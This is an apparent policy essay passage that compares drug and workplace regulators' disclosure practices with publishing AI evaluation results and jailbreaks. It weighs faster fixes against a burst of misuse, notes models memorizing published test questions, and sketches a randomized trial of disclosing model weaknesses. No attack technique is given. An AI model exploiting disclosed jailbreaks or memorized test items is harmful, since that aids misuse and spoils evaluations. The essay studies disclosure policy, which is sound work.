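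Companies can also become guarded without refusing outright. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at the firm Arnold & Porter, argued at an industry conference that the FDA breaks its own regulations by publishing letters about unapproved drugs. RAPS's *Expert: FDA’s real-time release of CRLs may violate law, hinder discussion with sponsors* reports her concern that drug companies would discuss their products less openly with the agency. Her firm advises such companies, so she may favor their side, but lawyers who advise them are also best placed to notice a change. Researchers could measure any change by comparing how many questions companies asked the FDA, and how much data they volunteered, before and after September 2025.

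In AI, UK AISI has kept its access to models while publishing unflattering results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also describes independent evaluations as critical to safety. But a developer can praise evaluation in public and still give evaluators less time or a more restricted model, so neither fact settles whether publishing such results reduces access.

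### Other harms that critics fear

None of these studies measured how often publication ruins an investigation. The risk was low when OSHA and the FDA published, because OSHA had already finished its inspection and issued its fines, and the FDA had completed a round of review. An AI regulator that published its prompts during an investigation would take a greater risk than either agency.

Research on software flaws is a better guide to whether publication helps attackers than the studies of drugs and workplaces, which didn't involve information attackers could use. In 2010 Ashish Arora and colleagues found that disclosing a flaw made a software maker about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given time. In an earlier study of attacks on decoy computers, Arora and others found that attacks spiked when a fix revealed a previously unknown flaw, then gradually declined. Publishing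 a jailbreak could similarly lead to both faster repairs and a burst of misuse, and the balance would be worse for open-weight models.

The evidence that publishing a test can spoil it is much stronger. Researchers have found models such as Baidu's ERNIE reproducing published questions, though some models did it far less than others.

If the petition against the FDA's letters is right, the agency exposed companies' secrets by failing to redact some documents properly, a harm that has more to do with haste than with openness. The petition asks the FDA to notify companies before publishing, which would let them point out such mistakes but would also let them argue for removing criticism.

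### Countries that publish more and countries that publish less

Drug regulators are hard to rank by openness because they disclose different things. EU law requires the EMA to publish its reasons for refusing a drug. The FDA has long published its scientists' reviews of drugs it approves, but until 2025 it usually kept its reasons for rejecting drugs secret. In Canada, companies withdrew applications for 11 new drugs between December 2015 and the end of 2022 after Health Canada found deficiencies that would have prevented approval. *New drug submissions in Canada* reports that Health Canada generally gave few or no details about the deficiencies.

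These regulators also differ in budgets, laws and markets, so even if one regulator's drugs were safer, that would not prove openness was the cause. Individual cases show more about what detailed evidence can add. Governments stockpiled the influenza drug Tamiflu partly because they expected it to reduce serious illness. Researchers from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, spent years seeking the full trial reports. They obtained parts of the reports from the EMA and later complete reports from the manufacturer, Roche.

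In 2014 they concluded that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, and that the trials did not reliably show that it kept people out of hospital. The following year, other researchers analysed individual patients' data and found fewer hospital admissions among people with confirmed influenza. Readers could not have debated this properly from the published journal articles alone. But governments had needed the answer during the 2009 pandemic, about five years earlier.

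### How well the evidence carries over to AI

Lurie's findings probably apply best to AI. Drug companies and AI developers both want customers and investors to think well of their products, and neither gains much from repeating a government's criticism. The 14% figure is specific to the drug industry, but AI developers also tend to report the tests that suit them, as DeepSeek did with V4.

Johnson's results depend more on conditions that AI lacks. A poultry plant's manager could read about a missing guardrail and check his own plant that afternoon. An AI developer that reads about a rival's jailbreak may have to retrain its model to remove the same weakness. OSHA also enforced established rules, while developers still disagree about what counts as an adequate safeguard. There are thousands of workplaces but only a handful of leading AI developers, which already study one another's publications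 closely. They would probably learn less from a press release than the poultry plant's neighbours did.

The pressure on AI developers would also have to come from different people. Consumers who use a free chatbot have little bargaining power, rather like workers in areas with weak unions. A bank that buys AI for 50,000 employees has much more, and so do engineers whom rival developers want to hire. Publication would therefore be more likely to change developers' behaviour on harms that worry large customers and engineers, such as leaked data, than on harms that mostly affect other people.

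The biggest difference between drugs and AI models is how quickly they change. A rejected drug is still the same molecule when the company applies again, so a letter published a year late can still be useful. The FDA's pause from April to July 2026 lasted long enough for an AI developer to replace a model. Findings about a particular model's score or jailbreak go out of date that quickly, but findings about how a company works may stay useful for years. For example, other developers could learn from a finding that a company never tested its chatbot with children's accounts, even long after that chatbot is no longer in use.

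Test institutes could produce better evidence. Suppose several of them pooled 100 moderate weaknesses they had found, told the developers about all of them at the same time, and immediately published 50 chosen at random. They would retest all 100 after 60 days, then publish the rest. If developers had fixed 30 of the 50 published weaknesses and 15 of the 50 unpublished ones, publication would have raised the rate of fixes by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 49. The interval would be wider if many of the weaknesses came from the same few developers. The institutes would have to leave out dangers that users needed to hear about immediately, so the trial could not show how developers respond to the most urgent warnings.
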